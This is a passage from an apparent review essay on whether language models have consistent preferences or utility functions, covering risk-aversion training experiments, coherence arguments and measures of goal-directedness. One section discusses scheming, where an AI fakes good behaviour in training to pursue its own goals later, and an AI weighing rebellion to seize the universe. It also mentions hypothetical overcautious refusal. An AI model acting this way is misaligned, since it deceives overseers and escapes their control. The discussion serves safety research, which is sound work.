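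To follow a single training run, researchers would save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and ask each one the same questions. This is feasible because the developers of some open models, such as Pythia and OLMo, publish their checkpoints. Mazeika and colleagues, Tak and colleagues and the portfolio study did not do this, so they do not directly measure when during training cycles disappear, independence begins to hold or a utility function begins to fit. Developers of reinforcement-learning agents routinely plot return against training steps, but a rising return shows that the policy is getting better at its task, not that it violates the conditions less often.

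An experiment on checkpoints would also need to find when a model's preferences become definite as well as consistent, because an untrained network that answered "A" to everything would look indifferent between all outcomes, which satisfies all four conditions. Pretraining checkpoints are difficult to test this way because a model that only continues text has no settled character whose preferences researchers could measure. Its answers depend on whose writing the prompt resembles.

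### What pretraining leaves behind

Some researchers have tracked values through training, but not whether models meet the four conditions. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses during post-training. Developers usually make a reward model by further training a language model on people's comparisons of responses. The study tested whether the original language model affects the reward model's scores.

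Researchers gave ten leading open reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every possible one-token answer. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma gave to these words, so the difference begins before post-training.

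To see how long the difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models lasts, researchers trained one of each on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The difference was largest at the start, shrank over the first four checkpoints, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without disappearing. In further runs, offsetting it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after that many.

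This is good evidence that pretraining influences which answers a reward model scores highly, but it can't show when consistency appears. A reward model gives every answer a number, so its ranking is complete and transitive at every step of training. Christian and colleagues did not test preferences between lotteries.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, followed language models themselves through post-training. They used a task from research on politeness. Someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, and the model must choose what the speaker will say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The researchers assumed that the value of a remark is a weighted sum of three utilities:

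U = ω₁ · U(informing) + ω₂ · U(pleasing) + ω₃ · U(appearing)

These measure how accurately the remark conveys the speaker's opinion, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it signals the balance between honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project.

The weights were estimated at evenly spaced checkpoints in eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training algorithms. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model had a lasting effect on them, apparently larger than that of the feedback or the algorithm.

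That quarter is part of the last stage of training. Each run started from a model that its developer had already post-trained, and the researchers fine-tuned it on good responses before the first checkpoint. The starting model's lasting effect could therefore come from earlier post-training as well as from pretraining. Like the Thurstonian fit, the method also assumes a utility function at every checkpoint. The changing weights therefore show that the models' trade-offs shifted, but not that their choices became more consistent.

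Post-training also changes models' attitudes to risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% increase in a model's ethics scores reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. Greater risk aversion does not necessarily make a model's preferences more consistent.

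*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares how reasoning models and conversational models choose between risky options. The order of the options and whether outcomes were described as gains or losses affected the conversational models' choices but not the reasoning models'. Comparisons between paired open models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning is a key cause of the difference. Much of this training takes place after pretraining. An agent with a single utility function would ignore the order of the options, so the training may make models more consistent. Or it may only teach them to calculate averages, which would not help them choose consistently among outcomes that have no stated price.

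Together, these studies suggest that some of a model's preferences come from pretraining and that later training makes its choices between gambles more consistent. None of the studies tested this combination directly, and the evidence about later training comes from comparing finished models.

### How fast a risk attitude can change

Researchers can choose when to train a preference into a model and measure how quickly it appears. They have done this with risk aversion, partly because of a proposal by Elliott Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's report on risk-averse AIs. The smallest intervention that Thornley and MacAskill cite is from *Tell me about yourself*, by Betley and colleagues (2025). After one training pass over 32 examples, GPT-4o made risk-averse choices between gambles and described itself as risk-averse without seeing the examples again.

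Thirty-two fine-tuning examples are too few to teach a model what a gamble is. GPT-4o had already finished its ordinary training and could presumably already predict how a cautious person chooses, so the fine-tuning only had to make that behaviour its default.

Developers who pay out real prizes can afford to train only on small gambles, but the choices that worry them involve enormous stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously at low stakes, then raised the stakes to astronomical levels to test whether the caution carried over. It partially did, according to Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), who repeated Zhang and colleagues' methods on four newer models in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*.

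The training target was an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, whose attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich it already is. Before training, Gemma-4-31B chose as this agent would in 25% of medium-stakes questions, 14% of high-stakes questions and 3% of astronomical ones. Fine-tuning on 1,000 worked low-stakes answers raised these figures to 59%, 50% and 34%, so the model was still less cautious at higher stakes. When 300 of the 1,000 examples contained options that tied for best, the figures were about 90%, 89% and 87%. Ties may help because they mark points of indifference, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses to measure utilities. Neither set of examples improved Qwen3.8-27B much.

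Dhoot and colleagues also tried character training. They wrote a "constitution", a short list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". The teacher was a copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt, and the student was the same model without it. The student answered 960 open-ended questions about careers, budgets, farming and other subjects, and training moved its word probabilities towards the teacher's. None of the questions was a menu of gambles, the format the researchers used for their main test.

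They tried twelve versions of the constitution and tested each student at ten checkpoints. The table shows how often the best final student for each model made the target choice, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The columns give the number of tokens the student had written during training.

| Model | Before | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million | End | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
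| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 59% | 59% | 58% | 57% | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 24% | 30% | 40% | 39% | 39% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 16% | 19% | 20% | 83% | 86% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 17% | 21% | 31% | 74% | 91% | 88% |

The Qwen models improved early and then levelled off, well short of their teachers. The Gemma models changed little for the first few million tokens and then improved sharply. Stopping Gemma-4-12B's training at 4 million tokens would have made the method look almost ineffective. The timing depended more on model family than on size, which is another reason not to infer how a model changes during training from a comparison of large and small models.

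The constitution's content seems to have caused the change. Gemma students trained on a risk-seeking constitution ended below 4%, while those trained on an unrelated one, about someone who looks after a small-town mineral collection, ended at 22% and 19%.

Dhoot and colleagues also measured how orderly the models' preferences were before and after training, using comparisons among 500 people, places, objects and ideas. Gemma-4-31B's attitude to risk changed greatly, with its rate of target choices rising from 14% to 91%, but the consistency of its other preferences hardly changed. Its transitivity went from 0.949 to 0.950 and its μ-decisiveness from 0.881 to 0.887. Both Qwen models became less decisive, and the drop was larger when the constitution described a risk-neutral or risk-seeking agent. So a risk attitude can change quickly in a model whose preferences are already fairly orderly,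 but we can't tell from these measurements how the order arose, because every run started from a finished chat model.

### A tendency is weaker than a utility function

Training can make a model choose cautiously more often without giving it a consistent utility function. Dhoot and colleagues' target agent values a coin toss for $100 at about $38, so it would take a guaranteed $39 instead but turn down a guaranteed $37. It would also choose a 75% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5. Its utility function determines the guaranteed amount at which it would give up each gamble, however the question is worded, which a tendency to pick the safer option does not do.

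To find out which of these the models had learned, the researchers changed the format of the questions. They put the choice inside a longer task, made the model act through a software tool, described the chances in words, or asked it to divide a budget between safety and a gamble. The best Qwen students made the target choice at average rates of 0.90 (Qwen3.5-9B) and 0.95 (Qwen3.8-27B) across these four tests, compared with 0.46 to 0.57 for models trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods. The Gemma students scored 0.77 and 0.75, below the 0.85 and 0.83 achieved by the best of the other methods.

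Another test used 64 favourable gambles that the target agent would accept and a much more cautious agent would refuse. Gemma-4-31B accepted all of them before training and none afterwards. When dividing a budget, it never put anything into the gamble. It scored 100% on the other three altered tests, where the target choice was the safer option. Always choosing the safer option would explain all five results.

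The student's caution seems to depend partly on the format of the question, which a single utility function over money would not allow. An agent that always plays safe on these questions could still maximise expected utility if its utility function flattened out much sooner than the target's. But on a separate set of menus designed to detect excessive caution, the same student made the target choice 62% of the time. The teacher, with the constitution in its prompt, accepted all 64 favourable gambles, so the student had learned something cruder even though it matched the teacher on the main test.

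The length of the answers suggests why the model families differed. Under the constitution, the model should write out its calculations before choosing. On the budget test, the best Qwen students wrote a median of 3,924 and 2,451 tokens, while the Gemma-4-31B student wrote 2. The instructions for the main test were to return only a label, without explaining the calculations, which may be why the Qwen students did so much better on the altered tests. If so, the early plateau in the table is partly due to the test's instructions, and the table understates what the students had learned.

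A model's description of itself can also change more than its choices. The best Qwen3.8-27B student endorsed 97% of a set of risk-averse statements, up from 53% before training, but made the target choice in only 39% of the menus. Training changed other preferences too. The same student chose smaller, sooner rewards 78% of the time, up from 33%.

Caution about money did not always extend to other goods. In Gemma-4-31B, target choices rose from 23% to 81% when the gambles were over computing time, but stayed at 15% when they were over lives saved. A utility function can treat lives and money differently, and the constitution asked for caution only about the model's own resources, so this difference is not in itself inconsistent. But an observer who knows only how the model gambles with money cannot predict how it will gamble with lives.

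The same problem arises with the size of the stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures how much of a gamble's average payout six models would give up for certainty. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% when the average payout was $10 and about 15% when it was $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol's figure rose from roughly zero to about 8% over the same range, while two smaller open models stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

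One utility function can produce a rise like this, so the rise is not a sign of inconsistency. But choices at low stakes do not determine how steep it will be. Dhoot and colleagues' target agent would also give up about 5% of the average payoff on a coin toss for $20, yet it would value a coin toss for $20 million at about $69. An agent that gave up 15% of the average on the larger toss would value it at $8.5 million.

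### Learning caution before learning to deceive

Thornley and MacAskill think the order in which an AI learns things could matter for safety. They worry about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue its own later. A schemer needs what researchers call situational awareness, an understanding of how it is being trained, what earns reward and what the wider world is like. It also needs a long-term goal that gives it a reason to pretend. If an AI acquires both before it has learned the intended goal, it may fake good behaviour and keep its own goal through the rest of training.

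They argue that a goal such as following instructions is probably slow to learn, because the AI has to interpret instructions correctly, choose suitable strategies and make the right trade-offs. It will also be told to do things like run businesses and make scientific discoveries, which seem to require situational awareness and long-term goals. So training it to follow instructions may give it the means and the motive to scheme before it has fully learned to follow them.

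Risk aversion looks simpler, since the AI only has to approximate one fairly simple function of its wealth. Thornley and MacAskill cite the 32 examples as suggestive evidence that it is quick to learn. They think developers could plausibly instil it before the AI has much situational awareness or many long-term goals. The AI would then have neither the ability nor a reason to fake its attitude to risk while learning it.

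They say that people can only speculate about how quickly AIs will learn different goals, and that caution learned from small gambles might not extend to the gamble of trying to take over the world. They also expect a real AI's preferences to be messy, dependent on context and poorly described by any simple utility function. Their proposal requires only a general tendency to prefer modest, likely gains to huge, unlikely ones, and the four conditions don't have to hold exactly.

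Critics reply that an AI could fake risk aversion as easily as any other trait. A scheming AI would choose cautiously in every small gamble that developers offered, then act on its real preferences when it had a chance to seize power. Critics also doubt that such strong caution about resources is compatible with many drives an AI might plausibly acquire. Defenders answer that risk aversion is simple, so an AI is likely to acquire it before it starts scheming. But they accept that it must work in situations very unlike training, where developers cannot safely test it.

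The defenders' answer depends on whether a model becomes cautious before it acquires situational awareness, but the experiments have measured only how quickly it becomes cautious. Betley, Zhang, Dhoot and their colleagues all started with models already pretrained on huge amounts of text, some of it presumably about how developers train AI. A model that becomes cautious after 32 further examples, or 8 million further tokens, may have acquired situational awareness long before. To be cautious about resources outside a textbook gamble, an AI must also recognise what counts as a resource and estimate its chances of getting it, which takes some of the same knowledge of the world that a schemer needs.

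A model that learns an attitude quickly may also lose it quickly. Qwen3.5-9B's rate of target choices fell from 59% to 54% while it was still training on the same constitution, and Ouyang and colleagues' results suggest that tuning for other purposes can shift a model's attitude to risk. Developers who instilled caution early would have to check that it survived all later training. To find out whether a model can learn caution before it understands how it is being trained, they could run the same risk-aversion training on checkpoints from pretraining and measure how much each one already understood about its training.

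## Why a utility function need not be a goal

If training gives an agent consistent preferences, an observer could write down a utility function that fits everything the agent would choose. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that such a function need not reveal anything the agent is trying to achieve, and gave as one example a robot that just twitches.

Let a history be the full sequence of what an agent observes and does. Take the robot's rule for acting, whatever it is, and define

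U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one the rule gives, and 0 otherwise

Every history the robot can produce has utility 1, the maximum, so the robot maximises expected utility. Utilities can be assigned this way for any rule that fixes one action for each situation. If a random number generator drives the motors, the analyst can wait until the robot has finished and then give utility 1 to the history it produced.

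The function has to score the history as a whole. The robot may not maximise a similar function that gives 1 point for each action that follows its rule. Suppose an episode can last ten steps, but the robot's twitch at the third step breaks its battery, so it scores only 3. It could have scored 9 by holding still at the third step and following its rule at the other nine.

The robot doesn't want to twitch, because if it did, it would look after its battery. Shah concludes that an agent can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed, because all behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agrees with Shah but treats the issue as more complex, and its author later lost confidence in the two definitions it uses.

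Shah also asks what the theorem would imply in a world without chance, where an AI could foresee everything. The AI would never face a lottery, so consistency would require little more than a ranking of outcomes. It would presumably be as likely to have dangerous goals there as in our world. If the theorem established that an AI has such goals, then in that world a ranking of outcomes would have to be enough to establish it, which is hard to believe.

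### What counts as an outcome

The robot passes the test only because the outcomes are whole histories. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If outcomes are places, the traveller has paid twice to end up where they started, like the job candidate who bought back her own contract. But a history includes the time in Paris, so on that view the traveller got a holiday for the money.

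With coarser outcomes, the theorem rules out many patterns of choice. Suppose an agent makes one strict choice between each pair of ten objects. The 45 pairs allow 2⁴⁵ possible sets of answers, or about 35 trillion. Only 3,628,800 of them match a ranking of the objects, which is about one in ten million. But if the analyst counts an object as a new outcome each time it appears ("the mug, when offered after the kayak"), each of the 35 trillion sets fits some utility function.

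The choice of what utility is defined over also affects the dispute over preferential gaps. Thornley's agent never accepts anything worse than what it has already turned down. It maximises expected utility if utility is defined over histories, but not if it is defined over eggs, albums and dollars.

The claim that an agent maximises expected utility has little content until someone specifies what counts as an outcome. The state of the world at a single time can omit things the agent cares about, such as whether it lied along the way. Defining outcomes as whole histories includes these things, but it also makes the claim empty, because any behaviour then maximises some utility function.

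It can be reasonable to include some details of the choice situation in the outcome. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, discuss Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who prefers larger apples at home. When the host offers a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest politely takes the medium one. If the large apple were gone, the guest would politely take the small one. No ranking of apples fits both choices. A utility function does fit if the outcome includes whether the guest took the largest apple on offer, and this detail also helps predict what the guest will do with pears. The twitching robot's utility function can't be used to predict anything, because the analyst has to know the robot's actions before writing it.

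### Agents that already pursue outcomes

Defenders of the original argument reply that it assumes an agent that pursues outcomes and shows that such an agent does best by maximising expected utility, so it was never meant to cover a robot that only twitches. They add that training makes agents pursue outcomes and, because it penalises wasted effort, would remove any preference for histories full of circular trades.

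This is a reasonable account of what training can do, but Shah's point still holds, because the goals now come from a premise about training and not from the theorem. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents, and objects only to presenting this as a mathematical result. The premise also needs its own evidence, because developers often reward a response for how it reads as well as for its effects, and rewards don't directly shape behaviour in situations that never occur in training.

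Competition might supply the missing premise instead, but only when an agent needs the resource in question to keep operating. Imagine a class of teenagers trading on a pretend stock market who don't care about finishing rich and all want the displayed prices to match their favourite numbers. Anyone who wanted money could easily profit from their trades, yet the teenagers are getting exactly what they want. A defender can answer that competition will remove them, because they will soon run out of money and leave the market to traders who care about it. But a chatbot that squanders play money in a conversation loses nothing it needs, because its developers decide on other grounds whether to keep it running.

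Grace instead objects that Shah's argument is about what follows logically, whereas a forecast needs probabilities. Consistency could make goal-directed behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it, just as dark clouds make rain more likely.

Grace also argues that an agent can look consistent from outside while its internal preferences conflict. In one example, an assistant bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for evening-only access. The user now pays $6 and cannot attend the morning classes. Suppose the mechanism behind the bot's choices favours both saving money and better memberships, but weighs them differently in each comparison. Then the bot is wasting money by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change, even though an analyst could say it wanted exactly this sequence.

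Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average. She thinks an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding dolphins. An agent that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it also achieves less than one that picks a side, just as a company that rotated three chief executives with different priorities would waste effort.

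She offers these as plausible hypotheses and grants that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. People still give inconsistent answers to Allais's problem, even though such a pressure could have acted on them for hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument also assumes that AI systems start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks, so consistency would refine goals the agent already has. She accepts that the argument may not apply directly to an agent that only tends to behave in certain ways and has nothing inside it resembling a preference.

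### When the utility function is the shorter description

Another critic of Shah accepts the construction but proposes a stricter test, under which a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected utility maximiser.

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 random twitches, each to the left or the right. A program that lists them needs about 1,000 bits. A program that uses Shah's utility function must contain the same list, to pick out the history with utility 1, plus instructions for maximising, so it is longer and predicts no better. With a chess program, by contrast, a list of moves grows with every game, while the rules of chess, the aim of winning and a method of searching for good moves take up a fixed amount of space and help to predict moves in new positions.

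A utility function can be simple and still fail the test. If an agent always picks the option labelled "A", a function that gives 1 for picking A and 0 for anything else is very simple. But the description "it picks A" is even simpler, so the utility function adds nothing.

Shah objects that the best way to predict a system may depend on who is predicting it. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops are pursuing some goal, which reflects those people's limited knowledge of computers. Measuring program length mostly avoids this problem, because switching programming languages changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount. However, no general procedure can find the shortest program, and when the record of behaviour is short, that fixed amount can determine the result.

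The results of this test are mixed for language models. Mazeika and colleagues used only 1,000 fitted numbers to predict answers to 124,750 possible comparisons. But when other researchers offered preferred outcomes as prizes for essays, the fitted utilities barely predicted the quality of the essays. A utility function can therefore summarize a model's answers efficiently without being useful for predicting the quality of its work. The answers may also have an even shorter description, such as "whatever most writers would consider better".

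### A formal measure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea of predictive usefulness into a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of an agent's actions. One assumes that the agent pursues a utility function U with some degree of skill, and the other assumes that it acts at random. For a single choice among n actions in situation s,

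MEG = max over β of E[ ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ]

where E is the average over what the agent actually does, and

π_β(a | s) = exp(β · EU(a, s)) / Σ exp(β · EU(a′, s))

Here EU(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all n actions. β stands for skill. At β = 0 the predicted agent acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably. Among all policies that achieve a given expected utility, π_β is the most random, so using it means assuming as little as possible about the agent beyond its level of success. For a series of decisions, the measure is the sum of the terms, and π_β takes later decisions into account.

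MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can see whether cheese is to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which predicts the 80% exactly. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with ln 0.5, or −0.69, for random guessing. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions.

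The score measures evidence. Over twenty independent trials, 0.19 per trial adds up to about 3.9, so the mouse's moves are typically about 47 times more probable under the cheese hypothesis than under chance. Doubling U halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident.

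If U may depend on the agent's own actions, every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the maximum score, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the analyst choose target variables that exclude the actions. A language model's text is its actions, so they think that measuring its goal-directedness towards that text would reveal little. But if an agent is pursuing something the analyst didn't think to measure, its score may be misleadingly low.

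One of their experiments used a small grid with a cliff, where the reward covered between one and four goal squares. For each version, they scored an optimal policy. As the number of goal squares grew, the score for the true reward fell, because success became easier and so gave less evidence of trying. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy. Even though the policy was optimal for the true reward, a function that valued only the nearest goal squares predicted it better, because the policy always headed for those squares.

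Later work has tried other approaches. Everitt and colleagues' score compares a model's performance with what its abilities would allow. Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes another approach, in which Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell from a network's activations whether its training objective had been sparse or dense, and took a sparse objective as a sign of goal-directedness.

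Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later, and all these goals produce the same movements on the grid. If there are two mice, each may also have to guess what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. They conclude that a score measures how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

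They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then used classifiers to try to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Networks can do the same task with very different weights, so the result is a good reason not to expect a goal to look the same in every network. It is weaker evidence against looking for goals in the activations of one network. Sorting points into two classes is also hardly a goal in the sense used here.

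Their conclusion about objectivity is stronger than their examples require. Once an analyst has fixed the variables and the situations, how much better one hypothesis predicts the mouse's behavior than another is a matter of fact. Putting the mouse in a maze with bread, for example, would settle the choice between "this cheese" and "any food".

### Summaries of choices or causes of choices

Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether utilities exist apart from the choices they describe. Behaviourists hold that preferences and utilities are only a way of redescribing what people do. Mentalists, including Dietrich and List, hold that they are real states that, like electrons, we cannot observe directly.

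Dietrich and List point out that the evidence for a theory is different from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. Similarly, economists' theories can be about minds even if their only evidence is choices. Dietrich and List argue that we should provisionally accept whatever our best theories require to exist. The best theories of decision-making require something that plays the role of preference, and playing that role is a large part of what makes something a mental state.

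This argument is weaker for language models than for people, because it works only if we have no independent reason to doubt the theory. We have such reasons for language models, since a model may be following textbook procedures when it answers questions about gambles, and it doesn't work harder for outcomes it ranks highly.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explain why the expected utility theorem can't establish that an agent's utility function describes its goals. We could represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences, understood as dispositions to act, stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but keeps acting to protect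 her. The theorem still assigns him his old utilities, because it uses only his preferences. Perhaps no real mind could be in such a state, but that would have to follow from some further law of psychology, which the theorem doesn't supply.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda added in 2000 that the same preferences can fit beliefs that aren't probabilities, if the agent combines them by a different rule. Utilities can likewise be replaced with other values if the rule changes too. Suppose one agent has utilities of 1 for a holiday, 0.6 for a dinner and 0 for nothing, and averages them weighted by probability. A second agent gives the same outcomes values of 2.72, 1.82 and 1, which are the exponentials of those utilities. It raises each outcome's value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. A 50% chance of the dinner is then worth 1.82^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 1.35, and a 25% chance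 of the holiday is worth about 1.28. The second agent prefers the dinner gamble, as the first does, and the two rank all other lotteries the same way.

Yet the step from nothing to the dinner is bigger than the step from the dinner to the holiday for the first agent (0.6 against 0.4) and smaller for the second (0.82 against 0.90). So if utilities are real quantities inside an agent, we can't tell from its choices even which of two steps is bigger unless we already know that it averages them.

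Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalist reading is better for describing agents, but that we need the behaviourist reading to say how they ought to choose. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, agrees with the economists and argues that even people who want to explain choices in everyday psychological terms should interpret the preferences in their models behaviourally. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* raises a problem for Dietrich and List: if having a preference only means being in some state that plays the right role, then a claim about preferences becomes just a claim about how an agent responds to its inputs.

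It is hard to get further with people because we can seldom change one state in a brain and watch what follows, but researchers can do this with a neural network. Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes to decode much of a large model's ranking, as a mentalist would expect, but decoding a quantity doesn't show that the model uses it to choose.

A better test would change the activations that the probe reads. Suppose researchers raise the decoded utility of a kayak by 0.4. If the model uses that quantity as a utility, it should favor the kayak more against every alternative, and the utility of a 50% chance of a kayak should rise by 0.2. If the model's answers changed only for choices where the kayak is certain, the quantity would affect choices without working as a utility. Tak and colleagues changed a model's gambling by adding emotion vectors to its activations, which shows that those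 vectors influence its choices but not that the model stores a utility for each outcome.

Failing to find a goal in an agent's activations would not settle whether it has one, either. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brains track progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reliably reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

### Reward, fit, aim and pursuit

Bales suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that a formal model of an AI's decision-making sometimes matters less than working out what goals, if any, the AI is likely to develop. Four things can be mistaken for an agent's goal. Suppose developers train a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese is always yellow and at the right-hand end.

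| | How to find it | In the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Reward used in training | Read the training code | 1 for reaching the cheese |
| Utility function that fits | Fit it to recorded choices | Cheese, yellow things and the right-hand end all fit equally well |
| What the agent represents as its aim | Examine and alter its activations | Perhaps a yellow patch |
| What it would pursue in new situations | Put it in mazes where the three features come apart | Unknown until someone tries |

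After training, the mouse can run through mazes without receiving any reward. It may have learned to seek something that went along with reward, and we can't tell from its recorded choices which feature that was. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest distinguishing a true goal from a spurious one by whether it still predicts behaviour after conditions change.

Even if we knew what the mouse represents, we might not know what it is pursuing, because it could detect the yellow patch and still turn right out of habit. A maze with white cheese on the left and a lemon on the right would show whether the mouse follows the cheese, but if it went right, we wouldn't know whether it did so for the colour or the position. Swapping the cheese and the lemon would separate those two explanations. Each new maze separates only the features that someone thought to vary, and a language model's training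 data contain far more features that occur together than any set of tests could separate.

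## What a utility description predicts about risk, resources and shutdown

Knowing that an agent maximises expected utility tells an observer almost nothing about what it will do. Knowing part of its utility function, such as how utility depends on money, can tell the observer a good deal. Suppose an agent's utility for having x dollars is

u(x) = 1 − exp(−0.01x)

A sure $40 then has utility 0.330, and a 50% chance of $100 has expected utility 0.316, so the agent takes the $40. A risk-neutral agent values the gamble at $50, so it gambles. Both agents maximise expected utility, and both may want the same final thing. For example, if both spend every dollar on paperclips, they differ only in how much they will risk to get more.

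We can't tell from the function's shape where the caution comes from. If a dollar always buys one paperclip, the first agent must be risk-averse about paperclips. But an agent that was risk-neutral about paperclips would make the same choices if its first dollars bought many paperclips and its later ones few, perhaps because cheap wire runs out.

### Caution that doesn't depend on wealth

This utility function has constant absolute risk aversion, the target that Thornley and MacAskill recommend in their report for Forethought. If the agent already has W dollars, the expected utility of a gamble that pays x is

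1 − exp(−0.01W) · E[exp(−0.01x)]

W appears only in a positive factor that is the same for every option, so it can't change their ranking. The same is true of any uncertain income that is independent of the gamble. Most utility functions lack this property. An agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth would take the sure $40 if it had nothing, but the gamble if it already had $1,000. With constant absolute risk aversion, developers can check an AI's choices against the target without knowing what it owns or expects to receive.

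The function also has a ceiling, because no sum of money reaches a utility of 1. A 50% chance of any prize, however vast, is therefore worth less than a sure $70. Thornley and MacAskill apply this to an AI that gives a rebellion a 50% chance of winning it the universe, and gives humans a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it for cooperating. The AI cooperates if the payment x satisfies

0.51 · (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

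which requires about $394. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand about 98% of the universe. If the AI thinks a successful rebellion is more likely than payment, however, a large enough prize will make it rebel whatever humans offer.

Making an agent more risk-averse doesn't always make it safer. An agent ten times as risk-averse values a 99% chance of stealing $10 at 0.63 and a 51% chance of any honest payment at no more than 0.51, so it steals. Constant absolute risk aversion also makes an agent extremely sensitive to losses. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, an AI that wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI with this attitude to human welfare might refuse valuable instructions that slightly raised the risk of disaster, or even try to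 drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare.

An agent's choices in small gambles are a poor guide to its attitude to risk. If the 0.01 in the formula were 0.000001, the agent would be roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, so it would look almost risk-neutral. Yet about $3.94 million would be enough to stop it from gambling on the universe. The frontier models tested in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* grew more cautious as the stakes rose, so the paper concludes that no experiment at a single scale can establish their attitude to risk.

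### Utility differences and effort

For the agent in the first example, going from $10 to $11 adds about 20,000 times as much utility as going from $1,000 to $1,001. Thornley and MacAskill argue that this difference means only that the agent prefers a coin toss between $11 and $1,000 to a coin toss between $10 and $1,001. They say it doesn't imply that the agent will hardly bother to earn another dollar once it has $1,000.

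How hard the agent works depends on how effort affects its utility, which the utility function for money doesn't specify. If effort doesn't lower its utility, it will earn every dollar it can, however rich it is. If earning a dollar always lowers its utility by 0.0001, it will stop at about $460. If the effort of earning a dollar is as bad for it as losing 50 cents, it will work for another dollar at any level of wealth. All three agents make the same choices between gambles that require no work.

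Thornley and MacAskill think that people work less hard as they get richer because they mind the effort, and that developers could train AIs not to mind it. But an agent that doesn't mind effort may still value something that money can't buy. If earning money takes time away from that, the falling utility of each extra dollar will still affect how the agent divides its time.

### From attitudes to final values

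Thornley and MacAskill also conjecture that training an AI's attitude to resources constrains what it ultimately values. Their argument starts with an AI that meets three conditions:

1. It values only paperclips and is risk-neutral about them.
2. It knows that each extra dollar buys one extra paperclip.
3. It chooses whichever action it believes serves its values best.

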